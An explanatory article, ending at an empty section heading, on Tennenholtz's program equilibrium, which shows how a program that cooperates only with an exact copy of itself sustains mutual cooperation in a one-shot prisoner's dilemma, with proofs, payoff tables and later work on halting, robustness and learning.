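# Program equilibrium: Tennenholtz's 2004 model and the program that cooperates only with its copy

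## Why does ordinary game theory predict defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on everyone's choices. Its standard prediction for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is that both players defect. Program equilibrium is a concept for games in which each player submits a computer program to act on their behalf, and the programs can read one another's text. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz showed that both players of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can cooperate under these rules, with neither able to gain by submitting a different program. They do so by each submitting a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

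The game dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists. Two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can stay silent or inform on the other. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing, whatever the other does. But if both inform, both serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

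### The game and its payoffs

Tennenholtz's example involves two programmers, here called Anna and Ben, who each own some private disk space and must decide whether to open it to public use. Opening the disk counts as cooperating, and keeping it closed counts as defecting. Both do better if both disks are open than if both are closed. But Anna does best when she keeps hers closed while Ben opens his, and worst when she opens hers and Ben does not. Ben's payoffs are the same with the names swapped.

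Turning this into a game in strategic form requires a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that records how much a player likes an outcome. For most of what follows, only the order of the numbers matters. Osborne (2004) points out in *Nash Equilibrium* that payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking of three outcomes as payoffs of 100, 0 and −2.

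The four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma have standard letters. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects alone. R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, to each when both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. With the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 it looks like this, Anna's payoff standing first in each cell:

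| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Anna defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

"One-shot" means that Anna and Ben play once and never meet again. They also choose simultaneously, which in game theory means only that neither knows the other's action when choosing, so Anna may decide on Monday and Ben on Thursday.

### Why defection is the better action

If Ben opens his disk, Anna gets 3 by keeping hers closed and 2 by opening it. If Ben keeps his closed, she gets 1 by keeping hers closed and 0 by opening it. She does better by defecting, which means keeping her disk closed, in both cases, so she doesn't need to guess what Ben will do. Game theorists say that one action strictly dominates another when it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. Defection strictly dominates cooperation for Anna and, since the game is symmetric, for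 Ben too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) derives this dominance from two inequalities, T > R and P > S. Here they are 3 > 2 and 1 > 0, but any other payoffs that satisfy them give the same result.

In game theory, a rational player picks the action that leads to the outcome she likes best, given what she expects the others to do. Turocy and von Stengel (2003) explain in *Game Theory* that such a player never chooses a dominated action, because she could always improve her result by switching to the action that dominates it. Anna can therefore decide from her own two comparisons, without believing that Ben is rational or even knowing what he wants. In most games, by contrast, a player's best action depends on what she thinks the others will do.

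Decent people might open their disks out of concern for the other person, but that concern belongs in the payoffs, and including it can change the game. Osborne sets this as an exercise. In it, the numbers in the table are dollars, and each player values a dollar that goes to the other at some fraction of a dollar of her own. If the fraction is below one half, the order T > R > P > S still holds and defection still dominates. If it is above one half, Anna prefers to cooperate whatever Ben does, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

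### Mutual defection as the only equilibrium

Dominance settles this game, but program equilibrium builds on a more general idea, the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced around 1950. Take a list of actions, one for each player. A unilateral deviation is a change of one player's action while every other player's action stays fixed. The list is a Nash equilibrium if no unilateral deviation gives the deviating player a higher payoff. With only four cells, one can check them all:

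- Both cooperate (2, 2). Anna can switch to defection and get 3, so this is not an equilibrium.
- Anna cooperates and Ben defects (0, 3). Anna can switch to defection and get 1.
- Anna defects and Ben cooperates (3, 0). Ben can switch to defection and get 1.
- Both defect (1, 1). Whoever switches to cooperation drops to 0, so neither wants to move.

Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. It is also a strict equilibrium, meaning a player who deviates alone does worse.

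Both players would still prefer the top left cell, where each gets 2 instead of 1. But moving from (1, 1) to (2, 2) requires both players to change their choices at once, and each controls only their own. If Anna alone changes hers, she gets 0. An equilibrium only has to be stable against changes by one player at a time, so it doesn't have to be good for the players as a group.

Leaving the decision to chance does not help either. Cooperating for certain and defecting for certain are pure strategies. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and the player then lets a coin or some other random device decide. Let Anna cooperate with probability p and Ben, independently, with probability q. Her expected payoff, the average of the four payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is

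2pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 2q − p.

Ben's cooperation can raise her payoff by as much as 2, while her own can lower it by as much as 1. She cannot affect q, so her best choice is p = 0 whatever q is. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium when mixed strategies are available. If the two probabilities had to be equal, the formula would become 1 + p and both players would want p as high as possible, but nothing in the one-shot game forces them to be equal.

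Real people often defect, but not always. In two experiments that Osborne reviews, with very low stakes and changing opponents, between 50 and 94 percent of subjects defected, depending on the payoffs and the design. In a later experiment, 78 percent defected in the last ten of twenty rounds. When subjects could talk face to face, the figure fell to between 29 and 70 percent. Osborne considers the evidence inconclusive because he knows of no experiment that carefully made the subjects' preferences match the payoffs on paper. For example, a subject who cooperates may care how the other subject fares.

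### Why "I will cooperate if you will" is not a move

Anna would naturally offer to open her disk if Ben opens his, and both would be happy with the result. But the table lists only two actions for her, and "open if Ben opens" is not one of them. It can't simply be added, because Anna would have to know Ben's action when choosing her own, and they choose simultaneously. Osborne does allow an action to contain conditions, such as an order to buy shares if their price falls below $10. Anna can follow that order because she will see the price before she has to buy, whereas she has to choose her action before she sees Ben's.

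The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a logical problem with rules that depend on the other player's action. If Anna and Ben both adopt the rule "do what the other does", two open disks or two closed disks would satisfy both rules, and nothing determines which it will be. If Anna's rule is "do what Ben does" and Ben's is "do the opposite of Anna", no pair of actions satisfies both.

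Anna could announce her offer beforehand, but unlike a binding contract, an announcement wouldn't change the payoffs. If Ben believes her and opens his disk, she gets 3 by breaking her word and 2 by keeping it.

If Ben moves second, after seeing what Anna has done, he can follow the rule "copy Anna", but he has no reason to. Once Anna has opened her disk, Ben gets 2 by copying her and 3 by keeping his own closed, so he keeps it closed. If she has kept hers closed, he gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by opening his, so he again keeps it closed. Anna can work this out in advance, and she defects. David Hume described the same predicament in the eighteenth century, with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, because whoever got help first would have no reason to return it, and both lose their harvests. For the two players to cooperate, a player who can see what the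 other has done must also be unable to drop the conditional rule once the other has cooperated.

### What repetition changes

If Anna and Ben play more than once, each can respond to the other's past actions. *Repeated Games*, a chapter of lecture notes from the Dutch research institute CWI, works through two rounds with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each player has 32 strategies, because there are two choices for the first round and, for each, sixteen ways to make the second choice depend on the first round's four possible results. One of those sixteen ways is to cooperate in the second round only if the other player cooperated in the first.

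Repeating the game still does not produce cooperation if both players know how many rounds there will be. In the last round, they can no longer reward or punish each other later, so they defect as they would in a one-shot game, whatever has happened before. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* explains that because the last round's outcome is already settled, actions in the round before it cannot affect what follows, so that round is also an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The same reasoning carries back to the first round, so the players defect in every round, however many there are.

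The argument fails without a known last round, because it starts from that round. Suppose play goes on forever and each round counts for δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1. (One can also read δ as the probability of another round.) Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A player who sticks to this gets 2 every round. A player who defects first gets 3 once and at most 1 in each later round, for a weighted average of at most 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ, from that round on. This is less than 2 exactly when δ is greater than one half. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium, though permanent defection by both players is also one. But Anna and Ben decide about their disks only once, so they can't use threats about later rounds to sustain cooperation.

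### Programs that a computer can run or read

In Tennenholtz's setting, each of the two programmers gives a program to a computer, which runs both programs and determines an action for each player. A program is a text, so a computer can either run it or read it as a file and compare it with other files without running it. Tennenholtz credits this double role, which programmers now take for granted, to John von Neumann's 1945 "first draft" of a report on an early computer, the EDVAC.

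The simplest programs name an action. Tennenholtz writes them as DO(coop), which opens the disk, and DO(defect), which keeps it closed. If Anna and Ben could submit only these programs, the game would have the same payoff table and the same single equilibrium as before. But Anna's program can also tell the computer to read the text of Ben's program and choose her action based on it. Anna does not know Ben's action or his program when she submits hers, but the computer has both texts before either disk opens, and she cannot change her program after the computer has read Ben's. Tennenholtz uses this setup to give a precise meaning to the instruction "I will cooperate if you will cooperate".

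## What do players submit in Tennenholtz's 2004 model, and what is an equilibrium there?

In Tennenholtz's model, each player submits one program, written in a language that all the players have agreed on. The model relies on the fact that a program can be both run as instructions and read as a file.

### The premise from von Neumann

In *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, von Neumann (1945) listed what an electronic computer would have to store during a long calculation, including intermediate results, tables of functions, starting values and instructions. These have different purposes, but he found it "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". If instructions are stored in the same memory as numbers, the machine can fetch them the same way, so one program can read another.

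*Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) describes the proposal as more cautious than its later reputation suggests. Von Neumann wrote "code" in the report, never "program", and he restricted how the machine could change its own instructions. One of the 32 bits in each unit of memory marked whether the unit held an instruction or a number. A number sent to a unit that held an instruction could replace only the memory address in that instruction, not the operation. Several of his colleagues also said that the ideas in the report were the group's, not his alone. Tennenholtz's model requires very little from the report, because Anna's program has to read Ben's but never has to change it.

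### The language

The base game here, whose actions the programs choose, is the prisoner's dilemma, in which Anna has two actions. In the program game, her move is to submit a program, so she has as many moves as there are programs, and the model has to define exactly which texts count as programs. Tennenholtz defines them in an appendix with a formal grammar, a list of rules for building every permitted text.

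The notation is Backus Normal Form, a standard way to define programming languages. A name in angle brackets is a placeholder that one must replace with something else. The sign `::=` introduces the permitted replacements, a single bar separates them, a double bar joins two pieces end to end, and Λ is the empty text. Tennenholtz illustrates this with a toy language whose programs print ones and twos:

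```
<program> ::= Λ | <program> || <program> | DO(<action>)
<action>  ::= (0,1) | (1,0)
```

Here DO(1,0) prints a 1 and DO(0,1) prints a 2. To write a program that prints 1, 2, 1, start with `<program>` and replace it with two copies of itself. Replace one of those with two more, which makes three. Then turn each of the three into `DO(<action>)` and fill in the actions, and the result is DO(1,0)DO(0,1)DO(1,0). (The derivation in the paper ends with a slip, a program that prints 2, 1, 2.)

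The real language works the same way with more rules. As in the toy language, a program can be empty, and one can join programs end to end. The other building blocks are:

| Building block | What it does |
|---|---|
| `X(1,2) := (1,0)` | stores an action in a variable, which has two whole numbers as its label |
| `DO(...)` | takes an action, or a variable that holds one, picks a move with the given probabilities and ends the program |
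| `IF ... THEN ... ELSE ...` | tests a condition, then runs one program if it holds and another if it fails |
| `STOP` | ends the program |
| `;` and `{ }` | mark the end of a command, and group commands that belong together |

A condition tests whether two items are the same (`=`) or different (`≠`). The items can be submitted programs, player numbers, variables or actions. An action is a list of probabilities, one for each move in the base game.

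In the prisoner's dilemma, the action (1, 0) means cooperating for certain, (0, 1) defecting for certain, and (0.5, 0.5) tossing a coin to choose between them. Nothing runs after a DO, so STOP only makes programs easier to read.

The less ordinary part is that the language has names for the submitted programs. P1 stands for the full text of player 1's program, P2 for the full text of player 2's, and MY PROGRAM for the text of the program in which the words appear. MY INDEX is the number of the player who submitted that program. With these names, one can write the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, here called the clique program:

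```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0);
ELSE DO(0,1);
STOP;
```

A condition in this language can depend on Ben's program only by comparing P1 with P2. The grammar has no way to quote a text, so Anna cannot write "cooperate if Ben's program is DO(1,0)". She cannot test for a word or a letter in his program either. Anything else a condition can mention, such as her player number or a variable that her own program has filled, has the same value whatever Ben submits.

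With two players, Ben's program can affect Anna's action only through whether its text is identical to hers. Any program she submits therefore determines two actions, one for a match and one for a mismatch. The clique program cooperates on a match and defects on a mismatch, while DO(0,1) defects in both cases.

### Running a program by hand

Suppose that Anna is player 1, Ben is player 2, and both submit this text:

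```
X(1,1) := (1, 0);
X(2,2) := (0.5, 0.5);
IF MY INDEX = 1 THEN DO(X(1,1)); ELSE DO(X(2,2));
STOP;
```

The computer runs Anna's copy first. It stores "cooperate for certain" in one variable and "toss a coin" in the other, then checks the condition. The condition holds because MY INDEX is 1 in Anna's copy, so DO calls the action in X(1,1). Anna's program cooperates and ends.

In Ben's copy the first two lines do the same, but MY INDEX is 2, so the condition fails and the computer goes to the ELSE branch, where DO calls the action in X(2,2). Ben's program therefore cooperates with probability one half. The two programs behave differently even though their texts are identical, and Tennenholtz later uses this for games in which the players have different roles.

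The two programs give a ½ chance that both disks open and a ½ chance that only Anna's opens. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, Anna's expected payoff is ½·2 + ½·0 = 1 and Ben's is ½·2 + ½·3 = 2.5.

### The definition

Let G be any base game with players 1 to n. Each player i has a finite set of actions Sᵢ and a payoff function Uᵢ. Tennenholtz writes PROGᵢ(G) for the set of programs that player i may submit. A program profile p = (p₁, …, pₙ) contains one program for each player.

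Running the programs in p produces a probability distribution over combinations of actions, as in the example with Anna and Ben. Write qⱼ(sⱼ | p) for the probability that player j's program chooses the action sⱼ when the submitted programs are p. The expected payoff of player i is then

Uᵢ(p) = Σ q₁(s₁ | p) · … · qₙ(sₙ | p) · Uᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ),

where the sum runs over all combinations of actions. Each qⱼ depends on the whole profile p, and not only on pⱼ, because a program can read the other texts before it chooses.

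A profile p is a program equilibrium if no player i has another program p′ᵢ in PROGᵢ(G) for which

Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ₋₁, p′ᵢ, pᵢ₊₁, …, pₙ) > Uᵢ(p).

This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, applied to the game in which the players choose programs. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such games at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the same point in a podcast interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*.

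But a unilateral deviation means something different in the program game. If Anna changes her action in the base game, Ben's action stays fixed. If she changes her program instead, Ben's program stays fixed but his action may change, because his program reads hers. The paper's Theorem 1, that the prisoner's dilemma has a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation, depends on this difference.

The pair of programs that Anna and Ben just ran is not an equilibrium. Ben's program doesn't depend on Anna's text, so if she submits DO(0,1) instead, he still cooperates half the time. She then expects ½·3 + ½·1 = 2, which is more than the 1 she expects with her original program.

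If both submit DO(0,1), however, neither can gain by switching programs. Whatever Anna submits, Ben's program defects, and the most she can get against a defector is 1. Mutual defection is therefore still a program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the same holds for any equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises. If each player submits the program that always takes their equilibrium action, those programs form a program equilibrium.

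But mutual defection is no longer a strict equilibrium, because Anna could switch to another program that always defects, such as "IF 1 = 1 THEN DO(0,1) ELSE DO(1,0)", and do no worse.

### Programs that never choose

The payoff Uᵢ(p) is defined only if every program ends by choosing an action. Tennenholtz excludes loops from the language, so every program halts. Each program has finitely many commands, which run from top to bottom without going back, and comparing two finite texts also takes finite time.

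*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow 2008) explains that the restriction prevents the programs from running each other forever. If Anna's program ran Ben's to see what it does, and Ben's ran hers, each run would start another and neither program would ever output an action.

Players can use a richer language under Tennenholtz's rules, but then each program must be certain to reach a DO whatever the other players submit. He calls this straightforward. It is, if one admits only programs whose form guarantees that they halt. In a full programming language, though, no procedure can tell for every program whether it halts, so one has to restrict the set in some way or decide what happens when a program runs forever. Later authors have done this differently:

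- Fortnow admits any program but makes time costly. Each step of computation multiplies the player's payoff by a number slightly below 1. He suggests 1 − 10⁻¹², at which a million steps cost about a millionth of the payoff. A program that never halts earns zero, and an opponent that does halt gets the most its action could have earned, with the usual discount for time.
- Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, assumes either that the programs always halt or that an endless run counts as some default action, such as defection.
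- Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, leave the payoffs undefined when programs do not halt against each other. In testing for an equilibrium, they consider only deviations to programs that do halt against the others.
- Duclaux and colleagues require a "mutually halting" set, in which every program halts against every program in the set, including itself.

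Whether a program can belong to a mutually halting set depends on the other programs in the set. For example, suppose a program cooperates with an exact copy of itself and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. It halts against itself, DO(1,0) and DO(0,1), so these three programs can form a mutually halting set. A second version with an extra space in its text doesn't match the first, so when the two versions play each other, each runs the other and neither halts. The set can therefore contain either version but not both.

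Even a program without loops can fail to choose. The empty text satisfies the grammar but contains no DO. The text DO(X(1,2)) also satisfies it, though nothing has given X(1,2) a value. Tennenholtz therefore adds a condition that one can check by reading the program: every branch must lead to a DO with a definite action. If a text breaks this condition or the grammar, the computer does not run it. The player who submitted it gets a payoff worse than any in the base game, and every player with a correct program gets one better than any in the base game. (A formula in the paper has the first of these inequalities the wrong way round, which would make a faulty program the best thing to submit.)

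With these penalties and bonuses, no program equilibrium contains a faulty program. If Anna's program is faulty, she gains by submitting a correct one, which earns her an ordinary payoff if Ben's program is correct and the bonus if his is faulty. In an equilibrium of correct programs, neither player gains by switching to a faulty one, because it would only bring the penalty. Tennenholtz can therefore leave faulty programs out of the proofs.

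### Chance, and who carries out the actions

A program can output a mixed strategy, such as Ben's coin toss, but each player submits a single program. Tennenholtz leaves randomising over programs for later study.

In Fortnow's model, the programs are instead deterministic, and players may choose among them at random. This lets players coordinate their actions. Suppose that Anna and Ben each write a random 0 or 1 into their program, and each program reads both digits. Anna's disk opens if the digits are the same, and Ben's opens if they differ. Exactly one disk then opens, and it is equally likely to be Anna's or Ben's. Neither player can change the odds by picking a particular digit, as long as the other picks at random. In Tennenholtz's model, two fixed programs that toss separate coins cannot arrange this, because sometimes both disks would open or neither would.

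Cooper and colleagues get a similar effect with deterministic programs that receive a sequence of random numbers as part of their input. In one version of the game each program has its own sequence, and in the other both also receive a shared one, which works like a public coin flip.

A computer cannot store every probability exactly. With k binary digits, it can represent a probability to within 2⁻ᵏ. With eight digits, for example, the closest it can get to one third is 85/256, or about 0.332. Tennenholtz mentions that the results can be adapted to this limit, but otherwise treats probabilities as exact. The limit doesn't affect the clique program, which uses only the probabilities 0 and 1.

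Tennenholtz points out that the computer need not have the power to open anyone's disk. It might only determine that both programs chose to cooperate, after which the two actions take place in parallel, as in any one-shot game. But the payoffs are defined by the actions the programs choose, which assumes that someone carries those actions out. If Anna could see the result and still keep her disk closed, she would be back in the base game, where she does better by defecting whatever Ben does.

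### A program as a function

Later papers usually do without a grammar. They describe a program as something that takes the other player's program text as input and returns an action. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which studies how language models play such games, uses this form, and so does Oesterheld. With two players, the payoff to player i is

uᵢ(prog₁(prog₂), prog₂(prog₁)).

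Each player's program runs on the text of the other player's program and outputs an action. The payoff table then gives the payoffs for the two actions. The equilibrium condition is the same as before.

"Program" can mean either the text or the function that the text describes. *Program Equilibrium—A Program Reasoning Approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) defines a program text as a string of characters, and its meaning as a function from the texts of all n players, including the program's own, to an action. Many texts can have the same meaning. The clique program compares texts, so it can treat two programs differently even when they would choose the same action against every opponent.

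Using a text as the input avoids a problem that would arise if players submitted rules directly. Suppose Anna and Ben did so, and each rule specified a response to every rule the other might submit. If m rules are available, there are 2ᵐ ways to assign "cooperate" or "defect" to them, and 2ᵐ is always larger than m. With three rules, for instance, there are eight patterns of response. So no list of rules can include every possible response to the rules on the list. A programming language determines which responses are available, because a player can use only those that some text in the language describes.

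The function-based definition leaves that choice of language to the modeller, along with several things that the 2004 grammar fixes, such as what a program may look for in the other program's text. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of a program that cooperates if the fifth character of the other program is an "a". He sees no reason to submit such a program, but the function-based definition allows it, while the 2004 language has no way to express it.

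The modeller also has to decide whether a program receives its own text. The 2004 language provides it under the name MY PROGRAM, and Oesterheld assumes that programs have it, as do Cooper and colleagues. A program can also be written to reproduce its own text without receiving it.

Tennenholtz writes that the exact syntax matters little as long as the language has assignment, IF THEN ELSE and a way to compare files. Anyone applying the model still has to choose the base game, the language and the precision of the probabilities, and make sure that the chosen actions take place.

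The equilibrium condition compares a player's program only with the others that the player could have submitted, so it depends on which programs are available. If DO(1,0) were the only program in the set, mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium because nobody could do anything else. Duclaux and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the set contain, for each action of the base game, a program that always takes it. Anna can then always submit a program that defects, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if she would not gain by doing so.

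## How does a program that cooperates only with its copy sustain cooperation?

Tennenholtz proves Theorem 1, that mutual cooperation can be a program equilibrium, by having both players submit the clique program, `IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0) ELSE DO(0,1)`. It compares only the programs' texts, which are fixed before either program runs, so the computer can check whether they match without knowing what either program will do. The rule "do what the other does" depends on the other player's action, so it left the outcome open when both players adopted it.

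### The proof of Theorem 1

Tennenholtz writes the payoffs as a for mutual cooperation, b for cooperating alone, c for defecting alone and d for mutual defection, with c > a > d > b. These are the standard R, S, T and P, so his condition is the usual T > R > P > S.

Suppose that Anna submits the clique program.

1. If Ben submits the same text, the condition P1 = P2 holds in both copies. Both programs run DO(1,0), and each player gets R = 2.
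2. If Ben submits any other text, the condition fails and Anna's program defects.
3. Ben's program then cooperates with some probability q, which gives him qS + (1 − q)P, or 1 − q with the usual numbers. The most he can get is P = 1, by defecting for certain.
4. Since R > P, Ben loses at least R − P = 1 by submitting a different text. The same holds for Anna with the names swapped, so neither player gains by deviating alone.

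Step 2 covers every other program, however complicated. The proof also works in any language richer than the 2004 grammar, as long as the language contains the clique program and its programs halt. Duclaux and colleagues, whose programs can search for mathematical proofs about each other, prove this step in one line by noting that a deviating player gets at most the larger of S and P, which is P.

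The equilibrium is strict because a player who submits any other text gets a lower payoff. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls the program IsMeBot and makes strictness part of the definition of program equilibrium: replacing either program must lower that player's payoff. Two clique programs satisfy both his definition and Tennenholtz's, but two programs that always defect satisfy only Tennenholtz's because their equilibrium isn't strict.

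Anna and Ben could not both gain by changing their programs together, either. In this game, their combined payoff is 2 plus the probability that Anna cooperates plus the probability that Ben does, so it can't exceed 4. Two clique programs already reach that total.

### Why a deviating player never gets the temptation payoff

The proof doesn't use the temptation payoff T because Ben can reach every cell of the payoff table except the one where he gets T. To get it, he would have to defect while Anna's program cooperates. But her program cooperates only if his text is identical to hers, and then his program cooperates too. (Identical programs can act differently if they use MY INDEX, but the clique program doesn't.)

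So T can be as large as one likes. In the infinitely repeated game, by contrast, a player who defects gets T once before the punishment starts. The threat of permanent defection then sustains cooperation only if δ, the weight of each round relative to the one before, is greater than (T − R)/(T − P). This threshold is 1/2 when T is 3 and 98/99 when T is 100. The clique program needs no such condition because it responds to a different text in the same round as the deviation.

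Anna also loses nothing by defecting on a mismatch, since defection is her better action whatever Ben does. She gives up only the chance to defect when the texts match. Ben's copy cooperates in that case, so defecting would get her 3 instead of 2. But a program that defects on a match has a different text, so it would no longer match Ben's.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. They name the clique program CliqueBot, after the "clique" of identical programs it cooperates with, and note that it is unexploitable. A player who submits it therefore gets at least P, whatever the other player submits.

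Being unexploitable isn't enough for cooperation, since a program that always defects is also unexploitable. But if an unexploitable program also cooperates with its own copy, two copies form an equilibrium, because a player who switches to another program can't get T, and R is the next best payoff. Duclaux and colleagues apply this argument to a program that cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. That equilibrium isn't strict, because the program also cooperates with "always cooperate", so a player could switch to that and still get 2. Two clique programs form a strict equilibrium because each defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even a harmless one.

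### A game with three programs

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, start from three programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and the clique program. If Anna and Ben can submit only these, the program game has nine cells, with Anna's payoff first in each:

| | Ben: always cooperate | Ben: always defect | Ben: clique program |
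|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna: always cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Anna: always defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Anna: clique program** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The four cells at the top left are the original prisoner's dilemma. "Always defect" still strictly dominates "always cooperate", since it earns Anna 3, 1 and 1 against Ben's three programs, compared with 2, 0 and 0. No equilibrium can therefore contain "always cooperate", which leaves four cells to check:

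- Both always defect (1, 1). A player who switches to the clique program still gets 1, and one who switches to "always cooperate" gets 0. This is an equilibrium, but not a strict one.
- One always defects and the other submits the clique program (1, 1, in either order). The defector can switch to the clique program and get 2, so neither of these two cells is an equilibrium.
- Both submit the clique program (2, 2). Switching brings 1 or 0, so this is a strict equilibrium.

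Choosing among the programs at random adds no further equilibria. If there is any chance that Ben submits the clique program, Anna does strictly better with it than with "always defect". So she would choose between the two at random only if Ben were certain to submit "always defect". But if she did, Ben would do better with the clique program.

The clique program earns Anna 3 against "always cooperate", 1 against "always defect" and 2 against its copy. "Always defect" earns her 3, 1 and 1 against the same programs. Within this menu, the clique program therefore weakly dominates "always defect", meaning that it never earns less and sometimes earns more. If Ben submits "always cooperate" with probability s and the clique program with probability r, Anna expects 1 + 2s from "always defect" and 1 + 2s + r from the clique program, so the clique program's advantage is the probability that Ben submits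 it too.

Howard (1988) used this comparison in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* to answer the usual argument for defection. He called the clique program MIRROR and imagined five copies of it alongside five programs that always defect, each playing every other program once with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. A defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, totaling 9. A MIRROR program gets 1 from each of the five defectors and 2 from each of the other four MIRROR programs, totaling 13.

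Mutual defection is less stable when players submit programs than in the base game, where a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Anna can switch from "always defect" to the clique program and still get 1. Ben can then raise both payoffs from 1 to 2 by submitting the same text. But Anna gains nothing unless Ben also switches, and the rules don't let him see her text before he submits his own.

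A machine learning experiment suggests that this can matter. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) studied players whose policies receive only a number measuring how different the two policies are, not each other's text. They trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation earned each player −1 and mutual defection −5. The networks took turns improving against each other.

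From random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. The paper explains that "cooperate with similar policies, defect against different ones" is the only best reply to itself, but if the opponent's policy doesn't have this form, any policy that defects is a best reply. A learner that starts among defectors therefore gains nothing by switching to this policy. The same explanation applies to the three-program game.

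The researchers next pretrained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random policies. With this pretraining, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. So the networks could largely maintain a cooperative equilibrium once pretraining had given them roughly the right kind of policy.

### Programs that punish the clique program

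With more programs available, the clique program may no longer weakly dominate "always defect". Suppose Ben can submit a program that cooperates with every program except the clique program. Against Ben's program, "always defect" gets 3, while the clique program gets only 1.

Barasz and colleagues point out that no program does best against all opponents, because for any program X, one can describe an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. A program can reward or punish any feature of another program's code, whether or not that feature affects how the other program behaves. The researchers don't expect such contrived opponents to arise naturally, but they don't have a formal argument for this.

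Anna's choice then depends on which program she expects Ben to submit. If he submits the clique program with probability r and the punishing program with probability t, her expected payoff is r − 2t higher with the clique program than with "always defect". "Always defect" is therefore better if the punishing program is more than half as likely as the clique program.

This doesn't affect Theorem 1. An equilibrium requires only that each program be a best reply to the one the other player submits, and no program does better against the clique program than a copy of it. Dominance is a stronger requirement because it concerns every program the other player might submit.

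Ben needs a language in which a program can store another program's text to write the punishing program. Howard describes programs that store a particular opponent's listing as data so that they can recognise it. Tennenholtz's language doesn't let a program quote a text, so nobody can write one that singles out the clique program for punishment.

The clique program weakly dominates DO(0,1) against every program in that language. If Ben submits a program other than these two, its text matches neither of them, so it acts the same way whichever one Anna submits. Both of her programs defect against it, so she gets the same payoff. If Ben submits DO(0,1), she gets 1 with either program. If he submits the clique program, she gets 2 with the clique program and 1 with DO(0,1).

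The argument works for any text that always defects, whichever player submits it. But a text can use MY INDEX to always defect when player 1 submits it and act like the clique program when player 2 does. If both players submit this text, Anna gets 3, whereas she would get only 1 by submitting the clique program against it. Ben gets 0, so the pair isn't an equilibrium.

### All the equilibria in the 2004 language

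The following derivation uses only Tennenholtz's grammar but is not in his paper, which doesn't list the equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma program by program. It covers two players who each submit a single program.

A program in this language can react only to whether the two texts match, so it must behave in one of four ways unless it randomises or treats player 1 and player 2 differently.

If both players submit the same text, any change by one of them causes a mismatch. The other player's program then takes its mismatch action whatever the new text is, so the deviating player does best to defect. (There is always another text that defects, since one can write "always defect" in endlessly many ways.) The four cases are:

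| On a match | On a mismatch | Payoff from two copies | Best payoff from switching | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defect | 2 | 1 | Yes, strict |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | Yes, not strict |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 3 | No |
| Defect | Cooperate | 1 | 3 | No |

The program in the first row behaves like the clique program, and the one in the second row always defects.

If the players submit different texts, either can switch to a third text without affecting the other's action, because the texts still don't match. Defection is therefore always better, as in the base game. So in an equilibrium with different texts, both programs defect and each player gets 1.

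An equilibrium also requires that neither player can gain by copying the other's text. Suppose Anna submits DO(0,1) and Ben submits the clique program. Both programs defect, and no third text would help either player. But Anna can get 2 by submitting the clique program, so this is not an equilibrium. The only equilibria with different texts are pairs of programs that always defect, such as DO(0,1) and a longer program that does the same thing.

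In this language, two players who submit different program texts never cooperate in equilibrium. A richer language would allow them to. Howard mentions that two programs could each recognise the other and cooperate with it, though neither would recognise a copy of itself.

### Random choices and unequal payoffs

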